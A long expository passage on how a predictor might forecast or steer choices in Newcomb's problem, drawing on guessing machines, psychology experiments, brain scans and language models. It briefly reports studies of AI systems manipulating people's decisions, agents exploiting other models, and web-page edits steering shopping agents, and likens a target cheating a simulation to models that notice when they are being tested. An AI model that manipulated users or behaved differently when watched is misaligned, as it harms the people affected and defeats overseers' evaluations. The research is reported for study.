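Scott Aaronson asked people in a class at Berkeley to press the F and D keys in any order they liked while a small program tried to predict each key. It was right about 70% of the time, according to Aaronson's *PHYS771 Lecture 18*. He later explained the method to the programmer behind a public version, elsehow's *aaronson-oracle* (2016). The program finds every earlier occurrence of the last five-key sequence and guesses whichever key followed it more often. There are only 32 possible five-key sequences, so the program needs to store just 64 counts.

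The same method works with two-key patterns, which are easier to follow by hand. Suppose somebody has pressed these 20 keys:

F D F D D F D F F D F D D F F D F D F D

| Last two keys | Times F came next | Times D came next | Guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| F F | 0 | 2 | D |
| F D | 5 | 2 | F |
| D F | 2 | 5 | D |
| D D | 2 | 0 | F |

The last two keys are F D, so the program guesses F. If the person presses F, the count in that row rises to six, the last two keys become D F, and the next guess is D.

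This person switches keys 15 times out of a possible 19, whereas someone flipping a fair coin would switch nine or ten times. Aaronson noticed that his volunteers also alternated too much when they tried to be random. With a short record, most five-key patterns have appeared once or not at all, so he suggests using three-key or four-key patterns until there is more data.

Aaronson couldn't beat the program, although he had written it and knew how it worked. When he challenged other people to try, it guessed between 70% and 80% of their keys. The exception was a student who said he "just used his free will", and it guessed exactly 50% of his keys. These are Aaronson's recollections as a teacher, and he doesn't say how many people tried or how many keys they pressed. But anyone can try the public version, and elsehow ran it on computer-generated random keys to check that it wasn't cheating.

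In his 2013 essay, Aaronson compared his program's 70% accuracy with an experiment in which researchers used brain scans to predict which of two buttons a person would press. Their predictions, made four or more seconds ahead, were right about 60% of the time. The comparison isn't quite fair, because those researchers left long delays between presses, partly to stop one choice from influencing the next. Aaronson proposed testing the scanner and a program given only the earlier presses on the same sequence.

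### Two machines from the 1950s

David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon, both at Bell Laboratories, had built machines that did much the same thing with electrical relays. The machines played matching pennies, a game in which two players secretly choose heads or tails. The machine won a round if the choices matched and the person won if they differed, so the machine had to predict the person's choice. Hagelbarger (1956) suggested in *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot* that machines that adjust to changing conditions could be valuable to telephone companies, whose customers' needs keep changing.

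Shannon's machine sorted the state of the game into eight situations by three facts: whether the person won the play before last, whether they then stayed with the same side or switched, and whether they won the last play. For each situation, it stored what the person did next on the two most recent occasions, so its entire record of the person was 16 yes-or-no entries. Suppose the person has just lost, switched and won. If they stayed with the winning side the last two times this happened, the machine predicted that they would stay again. If they stayed once and switched once, it chose at random. It also played at random until it had found some patterns, according to the memo that Boing Boing's *can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023) reprints in part.

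Hagelbarger's more elaborate machine used the same eight situations, but defined them by its own plays and results instead of its opponent's, and kept a counter for each one. The counter went up by one whenever staying would have won and down by one whenever switching would have won, with limits of +3 and −3. The machine also recorded its results from the last two times it had been in that situation. If it had won both, it followed the counter; if it had won one, it followed the counter three times out of four; and if it had lost both, it played at random.

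*Beating humans in a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy theory* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2019) reports that Hagelbarger's machine won 5,218 of 9,795 plays, or 53.3%. A machine playing at random would have less than one chance in a billion of doing so well. The win rate is also well above the 50.05% accuracy that Newcomb's problem needs. The people playing against the machine were trying to be unpredictable, which most people facing Newcomb's problem have no reason to do.

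Shannon's machine used about half as many relays as Hagelbarger's, yet it won about 55 to 45 when the engineers connected the two and let them play thousands of games. Breazu, Volovici and colleagues (2020), in *On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines*, rebuilt both in software and had them play ten matches. Shannon's machine was behind in three matches after 50 plays but ahead in all ten after 200, by an average of 112.8 to 87.2. Breazu and colleagues attribute the slow start to a lack of data, since both machines mostly guess at random until each situation has occurred a few times.

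They then wrote a program without the old limit on memory. It looks for the longest recent pattern that has occurred before, and falls back on shorter ones when the record doesn't favour either choice. It beat Shannon's machine by 113.7 to 86.3 on average over 200 plays. It most often relied on patterns three plays long and never on any longer than five, so extra memory would have been little use in games of this length.

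Tian and colleagues used a psychological model instead of a list of patterns. Their program models people as reasoning in levels. A person might expect the opponent to repeat its last move, or think the opponent expects them to repeat theirs, and so on. With two options, the predicted moves repeat after four levels, so the program needs only four. It estimates from the record how likely the person is to change level after a win and after a loss. It beat 27 of 30 volunteers.

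### What a record guarantees

All of these programs depend on someone guessing which habits to look for. In 1992, the information theorists Meir Feder, Neri Merhav and Michael Gutman proved that a single predictor can eventually do as well as the best member of a very large class of simple predictors, whatever the target does.

The class consists of finite-state predictors, which have a fixed number of states, a fixed guess for each state, and a fixed table that determines the next state from the current state and the target's latest choice. For example, a list with one guess for each of the 32 five-key patterns is a finite-state predictor whose state is the last five keys. Someone who had seen all of a target's choices could pick the finite-state predictor that makes the fewest errors on them. If that predictor is wrong 20% of the time in the long run, the predictor that Feder, Merhav and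 Gutman constructed will also get its error rate down to 20%, even though it uses only the target's past choices. They made no assumption about how the target produces its choices.

Their predictor sometimes has to guess at random. Suppose a program always guesses whichever key has been more common so far, and guesses F when there is a tie. If the person types D, F, D, F and so on, the program is wrong every time, although always guessing F would be right half the time. A predictor avoids this by randomising its guess when the counts are nearly equal. It can then use longer patterns to discover that the person is alternating.

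A standard method of weighting predictors by their past success, the same idea that Leshem's superpredictor uses, gives a figure for how long the record has to be. There are 2^32 possible lists of guesses for the 32 patterns. After n choices, the expected error rate of the weighted predictor exceeds that of the best list by at most

√(32 × ln 2 / (2n)).

This margin is about 10.5 percentage points after 1,000 choices and 3.3 points after 10,000. It is a worst case, and people with strong habits become predictable much sooner. But each key added to the patterns doubles the number of patterns, and so doubles the number of choices needed for the same guarantee. With 20-key patterns, a margin of 3.3 points would take about 328 million choices.

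The guarantee is only relative to the best finite-state predictor, so if that predictor is wrong half the time, Feder, Merhav and Gutman's will be too. This can happen even when the target follows an easy rule. Leshem gives the example of writing out every string of 0s and 1s in order, all run together: 0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11, 000 and so on. Every finite-state predictor is wrong about half of these digits in the long run, although a schoolchild who spotted the rule could continue the sequence indefinitely. Intelligence does help a predictor here, because finding a rule that doesn't show up as a repeating pattern takes some insight.

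The theorem also applies only to averages over a long sequence, not to any particular choice, so a predictor with a 5% error rate could still be wrong when the million dollars is at stake.

### Skill at a task and skill at predicting people

Chess programs show that being good at a task does little to help predict how others will do it. Maia predicted amateurs' moves better than the much stronger Stockfish did, because Maia was trained on amateurs' games. Stockfish can find the best move when an amateur will probably miss it, but it has no data on which move the amateur will prefer instead.

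Maia's first versions predicted the typical player at a given rating. Players with the same rating have different habits, which a program can learn only from each player's own games. *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2022) continued Maia's training on the games of one player at a time. The resulting personal versions were several percentage points more accurate at predicting their own player's moves than the general versions were.

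Still, these results mostly concern predictors that are at least competent at chess. They show that more skill can't replace a record, but not that a record would let a beginner predict a grandmaster's moves. Shannon's machine is better evidence that a record can let a much less capable predictor succeed, because it could only play one guessing game, yet it beat engineers at it.

Centaur extends Maia's approach to many kinds of decision. Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues described it in *Nature* in 2025. They built it by further training Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments in which more than 60,000 people made over 10 million choices. To predict someone's next choice, Centaur uses the experiment's instructions and everything that person has done in it so far.

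Centaur assigned an average probability (geometric mean) of about 64% to the choices made by people whose data it hadn't been trained on. Models that psychologists had designed for the individual tasks assigned about 57%, and Llama without the extra training about 56%. These figures aren't directly comparable with Aaronson's 70%, because some tasks had more than two options.

Binz and colleagues presented Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of human cognition, and many of the objections were to that claim. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers found that Centaur could recall 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, where people usually manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding gave it misleading instructions or none at all. Its predictions got worse, but on some tasks they were still better than the psychologists' models. This suggests that Centaur often predicts a person by continuing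 the pattern of their earlier choices without using any understanding of the task.

That is a serious problem for a theory of how people think. It matters less when the goal is only to predict accurately and the next choice resembles the earlier ones. Bowers's result is more worrying for prediction because it shows that Centaur can be badly wrong about people's choices when a task is set up differently from the experiments it was trained on.

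### A predictor who has more data than the chooser

Lê Nguyên Hoang argues that a predictor with a large enough record of the target could replace the all-knowing predictor in Newcomb's problem. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (Hoang, 2020) analyses a version in which the predictor uses the huge amount of data it has collected about the target to calculate a probability ω that the target will take one box. It then puts the million in the opaque box with probability ω.

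The target doesn't know ω but can have expectations about it. Let p be the probability that the target, on its own evidence, gives to its taking one box. Let σ² be the variance of ω in the target's eyes, which measures how far the target expects the predictor's extra data to move the forecast away from p. Hoang assumes that the predictor knows everything the target knows and more, and that both start from the same prior beliefs and update them by the rules of probability. He then shows:

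- If the target takes one box, the probability that the opaque box is full is p + σ²/p.
- If the target takes both, it is p − σ²/(1 − p).

The difference between the two is σ²/(p(1 − p)). Taking one box is better, on the evidential way of comparing actions, when this difference times the large prize R is at least the small prize r:

r/R ≤ σ²/(p(1 − p)).

Suppose the target thinks it equally likely to take one box or both, and expects the predictor's data to produce a forecast of either 60% or 40%. Then σ² is 0.01, and the opaque box has a 52% chance of being full if the target takes one box and a 48% chance if it takes both. One-boxing is worth $520,000 and two-boxing $481,000. With the usual prizes, even forecasts of 51.6% or 48.4% would be just enough to make one-boxing better. The contents of the box would then match the target's choice 50.05% of the time, which is the threshold from Lewis's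 formula.

This condition depends on how much the predictor's data reveals about the target's choice that the target doesn't already know, and it doesn't include the predictor's intelligence. If the predictor has only the same data as the target, σ² is zero and the target should take both boxes. Hoang also proves that giving the predictor more data never reduces σ². More data may not increase σ² either, since ten years of step counts from someone's phone could easily be useless for predicting how many boxes they will take.

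It may seem odd that an outsider could know someone's future choice better than they do. Hoang points out that people don't know much about how they make decisions, and that large institutions hire outside auditors to find out how their own decisions come about. He thinks social media companies may already be in the predictor's position, because they hold vast records of what each user clicks on and many users click without paying much attention. (They can also use what they learn to steer the user.)

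As Hoang acknowledges, the proof doesn't cover the most realistic case, in which the predictor and the target each know things the other doesn't. A real predictor might have years of data that the target has forgotten, while the target knows what it has been thinking for the past ten minutes. Hoang expects that more data for the predictor would still favour taking one box, but he doesn't prove it.

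The gap matters for an experiment by the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky that Neal describes. They falsely told their subjects that a program developed at MIT had analysed their choices throughout the session and used them to predict their choice in a final Newcomb's problem. Neal cites a suggestion that the subjects thought the program detected their initial inclinations. A subject who already knows which way they are inclined learns nothing more about the box's contents by choosing, so they should take both boxes even under evidential decision theory. In Hoang's terms, σ² would be zero for that subject, however long the record was.

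### Where records fail

Records are least useful just after the target changes its policy. Suppose that in some situation a person has stayed with the same side 50 more times than they have switched, and then starts switching every time. A simple count won't favour switching until the 51st switch. Hagelbarger's counter favours it after four because it stops at +3, a limit that he said makes the machine "forget ancient history." Shannon's machine needs only two switches.

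But forgetting has a cost when the target hasn't changed. Suppose that, in a given situation, the person stays 70% of the time, independently of what they did before. With a long record, a simple count will guess that they stay every time and be right 70% of the time. Shannon's machine remembers only two occasions. Both were stays with probability 0.49, both were switches with probability 0.09, and otherwise it flips a coin. Its hit rate is

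0.49 × 0.7 + 0.09 × 0.3 + 0.42 × 0.5 = 0.58.

A predictor therefore has to judge how often the target changes, and it can't fully determine that from the record, because a target that has never changed before may still change.

The predictor can also change the target's behaviour. Neal imagines telling people that the predictor is right 70% of the time, and finding that they then behave in a way nobody could predict with more than 65% accuracy. If the organisers announce 65% instead, the best possible accuracy drops to 60%, and so on down to 50%, which might be the only figure that stays true once people hear it. We don't know whether people would react this way, and a record of choices made before the announcement couldn't settle the question.

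A record may also contain nothing like the choice in question. Aaronson's program has no basis for a guess the first time a five-key pattern appears, and most people would face Newcomb's boxes only once. The predictor then has to decide which past choices are relevant. Somebody's record of voting or returning lost wallets might be informative, but finding out takes some understanding of the person. A more intelligent predictor would probably make better use of such a record. If the target makes the choice every day, the record alone is much closer to sufficient.

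Finally, a target can choose at random, which makes a long record useless, just as it made extra computation useless in Hibbard's game. Satat's *Mind Reader*, a report on a later version of the game, notes that people find this extremely hard without a coin or some other device. Aaronson's one successful student may have managed it, or may have been lucky.

But a record does reveal how often a target chooses each option, even if each choice is random, and in Newcomb's problem that is enough to make randomising expensive. Aaronson considers a target who takes one box with probability p, and a predictor who knows p and fills the opaque box with the same probability. The target's expected payoff is

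1,000,000 × p + 1,000 × (1 − p).

A target who flips a fair coin can expect $500,500, while one who always takes only the opaque box gets $1,000,000. A target who wants money therefore does better by being predictable, even though the predictor can't foresee a coin flip.

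## Control over what the target sees

Records of a target's past choices fail as a guide when the next choice is unlike the earlier ones. A predictor that controls what the target sees can avoid this problem by choosing the situation, and then it has to understand the target only in that situation.

Write P(a | x) for the probability that the target takes action a after receiving input x, where x covers everything the target sees, hears and reads. For any given x, the best forecast is the likeliest action, and its chance of being right is the largest value of P(a | x). The predictor looks for the input that makes this chance as high as possible:

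x* = the x that maximises [max over a of P(a | x)].

Suppose the organisers of a Newcomb's problem have 50 versions of the instructions, all with the same rules and prizes. Averaged over the 50 versions, the best forecast of a certain target's choice is right 60% of the time, but on one version it is right 98% of the time. The average for the other 49 is then

(50 × 0.60 − 0.98) / 49 = 0.592.

A predictor who gets a version at random will be right 60% of the time. One who always hands out the best version will be right 98% of the time, even if they know nothing about the other 49.

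A chess player can make an opponent's next move predictable by giving check in a way that leaves only one legal reply. Intelligence can also make a target easier to predict on some inputs, because a brilliant target will reliably choose $20 over $10. The predictor has less freedom in Newcomb's problem, since the rules and prizes are fixed and intelligent people disagree about the answer. But the predictor may still be able to choose the wording, the room, the time of day and what the target reads beforehand.

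### Searching for the right input

The predictor still has to find out which version is the predictable one. If the target is software, the predictor can try every version on a copy. Assuming each of the other 49 versions is 59.2% predictable, with ten runs per version there is about a 23% chance that at least one of them will give the same answer every time by luck. With 20 runs per version, or 1,000 in total, that chance falls to about one in 700.

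This would not work on a person, who would remember the earlier trials and might get suspicious or change their mind. A predictor with a copy of a program can record the results of all 1,000 runs, restoring the copy to its saved state after each one so that it has no memory of the earlier runs.

Resetting also lets the predictor test inputs before the target makes its real choice, which it usually can't do otherwise. If one input in a thousand produces the action the predictor wants, trying inputs at random will take about a thousand runs on average, and the predictor doesn't need to know why the successful input works. If the target is deterministic and the real input is exactly the same as the tested one, one successful run is enough to show that the input will work.

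Oliver Habryka's *Diagonalization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, divides this kind of attack into three steps and matches each of them to a defence:

| What the attacker does | What the target can do about it |
|---|---|
| Gets information about the target and builds a model of it | Remove adversaries from its surroundings, so that they learn less |
| Samples the model to see what the target would do | Behave erratically, so that the attacker needs more samples |
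| Searches for inputs that reliably produce the action it wants | Ignore channels that the attacker can control |

Habryka lists the first defence under the second step, but he describes it as stopping adversaries from gathering information and building a model. He writes about opponents who are "more competent" than their victims, and he counts an opponent as strictly more competent if it can easily predict everything the victim will do. He adds in a footnote that an opponent with more time to spend on the conflict would also count. So his attacker doesn't have to be more intelligent than the target in the sense used here.

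A commenter on the post argues that erratic behaviour is a bad idea once an attacker has a complete model of the target, because the attacker may have been trying to produce that behaviour. The commenter recommends acting conservatively, sticking to a protocol and doing nothing where possible, since a small set of actions leaves the attacker fewer to induce. This makes the target harder to steer but easier to predict. In Newcomb's problem, this helps the target, because if it takes one box whatever it sees, no input will make it do anything else, and it gets the million.

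### Picking a card

Magicians use an old technique called forcing to influence a spectator's choice without the spectator noticing. Olson, Amlani and colleagues (2015), in *Influencing choice without awareness*, tested one version on the streets and university campuses of Vancouver. Olson, a professional magician, asked people to choose a card by glancing at one while he flipped through a deck. The flip took about half a second, and he showed one card for longer than the rest. He then asked which card they had chosen and whether the choice had felt free.

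Of the 105 people in the analysis, 103 chose the card Olson had intended. That count includes the 8% who named the other card of the same value and colour. Olson had taken that card out of the deck, so they were assumed to have misread the suit. Of the 103, 91% said they had chosen freely. When he asked 61 of them for their reasons, about half had none, and some gave reasons that couldn't be right, such as the bright colour of a card that was black.

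The magician knew nothing about these people and treated them all the same way, but he did need to know how people in general react to a fast sequence of cards. As a forecast, his 98% accuracy among about 52 options is far better than anything the earlier programs achieved with only two.

The setting was very favourable, though, because the forced card was probably the only one that people in the street could see clearly, so the trick came close to removing the alternatives. Some of them also said they had felt nervous and under pressure, which may have made them more compliant. When Olson and colleagues moved the trick to a computer, they showed 26 cards in rapid succession, with one on screen for two to seven times as long as the others. The 43 participants chose that card on only 30% of trials, which is still about eight times the rate expected by chance.

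More deliberate choices are harder to force. Pailhès and Kuhn (2020), in *Subtly encouraging more deliberate decisions*, had a magician lay four cards face down in a row and ask people to push one forward. The third card from the left is the easiest to reach, and 52% of people chose it. The force worked less well when the magician reminded them that they were making a decision. A target in Newcomb's problem has plenty of time to deliberate, so tricks like these would probably help a predictor much less.

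### Steering a series of choices

A predictor who meets the target repeatedly can adjust the input after each choice. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built a program that did this to people trying to earn money. Each person chose 100 times between two squares on a screen and found out after each choice whether it had earned one cent. Before each choice, the program set which squares would pay, and it was designed to make people prefer one particular square. It couldn't simply assign more rewards to that square, because it had to assign exactly 25 to each.

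The work had three stages:

1. The researchers trained a small neural network to predict people's choices, using records of 484 people who had done the task under other reward schedules.
2. They froze that network and had a second one play against it over and over, learning by trial and error which rewards led it to choose the target square.
3. They let the second network set the rewards for 157 new people.

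The new people chose the target square 70% of the time, although both squares had the same number of rewards. The program's main tactic was to put rewards on the other square when the person was unlikely to choose it. Some people tended to go back to the target square after trying the other one and finding nothing, so the program put a reward on the other square just after they left it.

The frozen network served as a resettable copy of the target. Dezfouli and colleagues say that training directly on people would have needed too many trials to be feasible. The copy was imperfect, since the program got the network to make the target choice 76.4% of the time but real people only 70%. It still had to resemble people fairly closely. A program trained on a standard learning algorithm instead got only 58.1% when tested on the network that imitated people. None of this took much intelligence, as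 the imitation network had at most ten cells and neither network could do anything except this task.

In the second experiment, people had to press a key when they saw one symbol and hold back when they saw a rarer one. The program chose the order of 350 symbols without feedback from the person. It raised the average number of errors from 9.5 to 11.7, mostly by moving the rare symbols towards the end, when people made more errors. In the third, people decided how much money to entrust to the program over ten rounds. One version was designed to maximise its own earnings, so it repaid generously at first and then kept more and more. Another, designed to equalise earnings, steered people towards a fairer result, so the method can also benefit the target.

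A program can steer people just as strongly without a trained model. In 2019, Dan and Loewenstein's *From choice architecture to choice engineering* announced a competition to find the best reward schedule for the same two-option task. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes the winning program, which followed a few handwritten rules. It paid out on every second choice of the target option, then every third, then every fourth, and it suspended the pattern whenever the person tried the other option. The 262 people who faced it chose the target option 69.8% of the time and earned no more than they would have by choosing at random.

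Always forecasting "target option" would have been right 69.8% of the time, about as often as Aaronson's program guessed keys correctly. Unlike Aaronson's program, which had to learn each person's habits, this one created the habit it relied on. In both experiments, the program controlled everything that mattered. In ordinary life, small changes to how people see their options may do very little. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite a review which found that the average effect of such "nudges" is close to zero after correcting for the tendency to publish only successful studies.

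Conversation gives a program more ways to influence people. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, 2025) reports a trial in which 233 people discussed decisions with an AI system. In financial decisions, 62.3% of those whose system had a hidden manipulative aim shifted towards the harmful option, compared with 35.8% of those with a neutral system. Giving the manipulative system a list of established psychological strategies made no clear difference.

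AI systems can be influenced in the same way. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) describes a program that edits web pages before an AI shopping agent reads them. Small additions to the page changed the agents' choices in most product categories, and most agents decided quickly without scrolling for more information. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an agent trained against a fixed copy of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in a bargaining game. The agent began to exploit the copy after about 50 training steps. The same kind of training didn't produce exploitation when the opponent used a strategy similar to tit for tat, which answers cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. The agent learned to cooperate instead, because no other strategy earned a higher reward. That opponent was also fixed, so a target can be easy to practise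 against without being exploitable.

### When the forecast is part of the input

A predictor can also tell the target what it has forecast. In Newcomb's problem this reveals what the opaque box holds, so it may change the choice. There are four ways a target could respond:

| If told "you will take one box" (the box is full) | If told "you will take both" (the box is empty) | Forecasts that come true |
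|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | Takes both | Either |
| Takes one box | Takes one box | Only "one box" |
| Takes both | Takes both | Only "both" |
| Takes both | Takes one box | Neither |

The first row might describe someone who thinks taking the extra thousand is greedy when the million is there, but sees no point in leaving it when the million isn't. A predictor that faces only people like this can be right every time while deciding for itself who gets the million. Its announcement determines which of two ways each person behaves, so it doesn't need to guess what they were going to do. If the organisers judge it on accuracy alone, it has no reason to pick the announcement that is better for the target. If it has a copy of the target that it can reset, it can find out which row the target belongs to in two runs.

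The fourth row describes an avoider. No definite announcement about it can be right, but an announced probability sometimes can be. Let f(p) be the probability that the target takes one box after hearing that this probability is p. An announcement is accurate when f(p) = p. If f changes smoothly, at least one such p exists, because f starts at or above zero and ends at or below one, so it must equal p somewhere. For a target with f(p) = 1 − p, the only accurate announcement is 50%, which is useless to the predictor. An avoider can make every announced probability inaccurate by reacting abruptly, for example by taking one box whenever p is below 0.5 and both boxes otherwise.

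### A target that may be the simulation

If a simulated copy receives the same input as the real target, neither can tell from that input which one it is. Scott Aaronson and the statistician Radford Neal independently used this to argue for taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

In *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, Aaronson notes that a target can base its choice on anything it remembers. His imaginary target recalls a disliked summer-camp counsellor and some hidden candy bars, counts the letters in a few of the words, and takes one box because the total is odd. Anyone who reliably predicts this choice must be able to reproduce the target's memories and train of thought. Aaronson counts anything that can do so as another copy of the target. The target therefore can't know whether it is standing in front of the real boxes or is part of the predictor's calculation.

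This gives even a causal decision theorist a reason to take one box. Let s be the probability, in the target's eyes, that it is the simulated one. If it is, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real target's box. If it is the real one, taking one box costs $1,000. If all it cares about is how much the real target gets, one box is better when

s × 1,000,000 > (1 − s) × 1,000,

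or s > 1/1001. A target that considers itself equally likely to be either is far above this threshold. Practice runs with the same input don't change the answer as long as a single run settles what goes in the box, because the target is still as likely to be in that run as in the real room.

In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, Radford Neal (2006) notes that the argument assumes the simulated being is conscious, which follows if the right mental processes are enough for consciousness whatever they run on. The being must also care what happens to the real target, or have planned to give the money to charity anyway. Neal uses the argument to answer Nozick's point that a friend who could see into both boxes would advise taking both. If the target is the simulated one, the friend may not exist, and a real friend who understood the situation would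 recommend taking one box.

The argument survives some kinds of error in the predictions. Neal imagines an accurate simulation whose results a careless assistant sometimes mixes up, which gives no individual target any reason to expect to be an exception. But if the simulation tends to go wrong when the target thinks of a particular argument, then a target that has thought of it may be able to beat the predictor. So may one that spots any difference between the simulation and the real room. It could take one box in the simulation and both in reality, and walk away with $1,001,000. (AI developers have a similar problem with models that notice when they are being tested.)

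Commenters on Aaronson's post objected that a predictor needs to reproduce only the part of the mind that picks the boxes. He replied that people could let any memory affect the choice. That's true, but most people probably don't. One commenter joked that if Aaronson's solution became famous, the predictor would only need to ask whether the person had read and accepted it. A predictor can also predict someone who always takes one box on principle without knowing their unrelated memories, such as those of summer camp.

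Neal thinks that anyone who takes the problem seriously as a paradox should at least hint at how accurate prediction could work without simulation or backward causation. Olson's card trick is one such hint, since it succeeded 98% of the time without simulating anyone. But the people it worked on had half a second to choose, and Neal could fairly reply that nobody has done the same to people who are thinking hard. A predictor that relies on records or on steering the target's choice contains no copy of the target, so a target that knows this has no reason to wonder whether it is a copy.

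### Whether steering counts as predicting

The magician predicted which card people would choose, even though he also caused them to choose it. To decide which card to linger on, he needed a correct belief about how people would respond. The program that Dezfouli and colleagues built depended on prediction even more, since it had to predict where each person would look next so that it could hide rewards elsewhere.

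The objection can matter in Newcomb's problem, depending on how the predictor uses its influence. Suppose it steers everybody towards taking one box, succeeds 98% of the time and always fills the opaque box. Its forecasts are 98% accurate, but the 2% who take both boxes get $1,001,000. It forecasts one-boxing for everybody, so it is wrong about every two-boxer. Under both decision theories, a target who knows how it works should take both boxes.

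Suppose the predictor flips a coin for each person. On heads it fills the box and steers the person towards taking one box, and on tails it leaves the box empty and steers them towards taking both. If the steering succeeds 70% of the time in each direction, 70% of the people who take one box will find the million, compared with 30% of those who take both. The evidential expected value is then $700,000 for one-boxing and $301,000 for two-boxing. This is a Newcomb's problem even though the predictor didn't know what any of these people would have done without steering.

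It stops being one if the target notices the steering. A target who can tell that the instructions are pushing them towards one box can infer, before choosing, that the opaque box is full, just as the philosophy student in Neal's story could infer that hers was empty. The predictor's influence therefore has to go unnoticed, as it did with most of the people who picked Olson's card.

A predictor can't rely on steering when its forecast has to hold in situations it doesn't control. In the example with 50 versions of the instructions, a predictor can be right 98% of the time by always using the best version. If somebody else gives the target one of the other versions, the best possible forecast is right only 59% of the time on average, and a predictor that has studied only the best version may do no better than a coin flip.

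## Looking or acting before the target decides

A predictor that can't choose what the target will see may still be able to choose when to observe it or act. Timing can help in three ways. The predictor can detect a choice while the target is still forming it. It can examine the target much earlier, when the target is simpler or knows less. Or it can commit to its own move first, so that the target can only respond.

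### How fast the predictor has to be

If L is the lead time, measured from the predictor's last useful information about the target, the forecast arrives in time only if

time to observe + time to compute < L.

The target's intelligence doesn't appear in this condition. A target that decides faster shortens L, and one that is harder to read lengthens the computation, but neither trait has much to do with how well the target solves problems.

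A robot from the Ishikawa laboratory at the University of Tokyo meets the condition in rock-paper-scissors and wins every game. Katsuki, Yamakawa and Ishikawa (2015) describe the method in *High-speed Human / Robot Hand Interaction System*. A camera checks the shape of the player's hand every 2 milliseconds. A program finds a fingertip, counts how often the image switches between black and white along a line beside it, and identifies the throw from that count. The robot's hand then makes the winning throw within 30 milliseconds.

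The player takes about 60 ms to form a throw. To finish at the same time, the robot must identify the throw within about 30 ms of the player's hand starting to change. If the three throws first look different at 20 ms, the lead time is 10 ms. The camera uses up to 2 ms of that, leaving at least 8 ms for computing. In a filmed game, the robot started moving at about 30 ms and the two hands finished almost together. The robot could finish slightly late without anybody noticing, because people see only about 30 images a second.

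The robot ran on a desktop PC with Windows XP and kept no record of the player's habits. No strategy for choosing throws could beat it, because the choice was visible in the player's fingers before the throw was complete.

The robot is arguably reacting to a choice the player has already made. In Newcomb's problem, the equivalent would be a machine that fills the opaque box while the target is reaching for it. Neal's rules exclude this because they give the target ample time to think after the predictor fills the box. The philosopher Peter Slezak had suggested building a predictor around brain signals that appear 350 to 400 ms before a person is aware of deciding. Neal calls a gap of less than half a second between prediction and choice "ridiculous".

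### Reading a choice from a brain scan

Brain scans can give a predictor several seconds of lead time, but with much lower accuracy. Soon, Brass and colleagues (2008), in *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain*, asked people in a scanner to press a left or right button whenever they felt the urge. A letter on a screen changed every half second, and after each press people reported which letter was showing when they decided. By these reports, 88.6% of decisions came in the second before the press. The researchers then trained a program to predict from patterns of brain activity which button a person would press.

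Two regions, one at the very front of the brain and one further back, contained information about the choice 7 seconds before people were aware of making it. The program used these early signals to predict the choice with at best about 60% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The scanner measures changes in blood flow, which lag behind nerve cell activity, so Soon and colleagues estimate that the activity began up to 10 seconds before people were aware of their choice. If the lead time is 10 seconds, about 5 seconds remain for computing a prediction after subtracting about 3 seconds for the lag and 2 seconds for recording one image.

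That is plenty of time for a computer, but the researchers made no live forecasts. They analysed the recordings afterwards and counted back from each decision. A live predictor wouldn't know in advance when the decision would come. The scans did contain some information about its timing, but only from about 5 seconds beforehand and mainly in other brain regions.

In *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI*, Bode, He and colleagues (2011) repeated the experiment with a more powerful scanner. The predictive patterns became more stable as the decision approached. The researchers had selected people who chose neither button more than twice as often as the other. For someone at that limit, a predictor without a scanner could be right two times out of three by always guessing the more frequent button.

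An accuracy of 60% would be more than enough for the two decision theories to give different answers in Newcomb's problem. But the people in these experiments had no reason to prefer either button and nothing to think through before pressing one.

Researchers also disagree about what such signals show. The dispute began with the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet, who asked people to flex a wrist whenever they liked. *Scientific Challenges to Free Will and Moral Responsibility* recounts that an electrical signal, the readiness potential, appeared about 550 ms before the movement, but people reported feeling the urge only about 200 ms before it. Some readers concluded that the brain had decided before people felt the urge. Libet thought people could still call off the movement at the last moment, according to National Geographic's *Unconscious brain activity shapes our decisions*.

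*Free Will, Determinism, and Epiphenomenalism* raises a different doubt, that the readiness potential might help bring about a decision without affecting which option the person picks. The signals Soon and colleagues found do seem to be related to the option, since they differ between left and right choices. The paper argues that even these signals give no good reason to think the choice is determined in advance. They predict the choice with 60% accuracy, so they could reflect a slight leaning that people often don't follow.

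In 2012, Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene proposed that the readiness potential mostly reflects random fluctuations. If people move when fluctuating brain activity crosses a threshold, the average of the recordings made just before each movement will show a steady rise, even if nobody had decided to move when the rise began.

A predictor can use a signal without settling this argument, as long as the signal correlates with the choice. Whether the person can still change course matters more. Medical Xpress (2008) reported that John-Dylan Haynes, who led the 2008 study, and his colleagues didn't yet know whether people could reverse a decision that these brain regions had prepared. In 2016, Matthias Schultze-Kraft, Haynes and others tested this for the readiness potential. People tried to earn points by pressing a button while a computer monitored their brain signals and showed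 a stop signal when it detected that they were about to move. They could still cancel the movement if the stop signal came more than about 200 ms before the movement would have begun. A predictor who waits until this point can be nearly certain that the person will move, but has only about a fifth of a second to use the forecast.

A more detailed scan might allow better forecasts at longer range. Aaronson thinks it is an open scientific question how well anyone could ever predict a human brain without destroying it.

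### Reading a language model's answer before it has finished reasoning

A language model is much easier to examine than a brain, because whoever runs it can record all of its activations, the numbers it computes internally. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers have tried to predict the answer from these activations before that reasoning is complete. They usually use a probe, a small statistical program that learns from examples which activations go with which answer.

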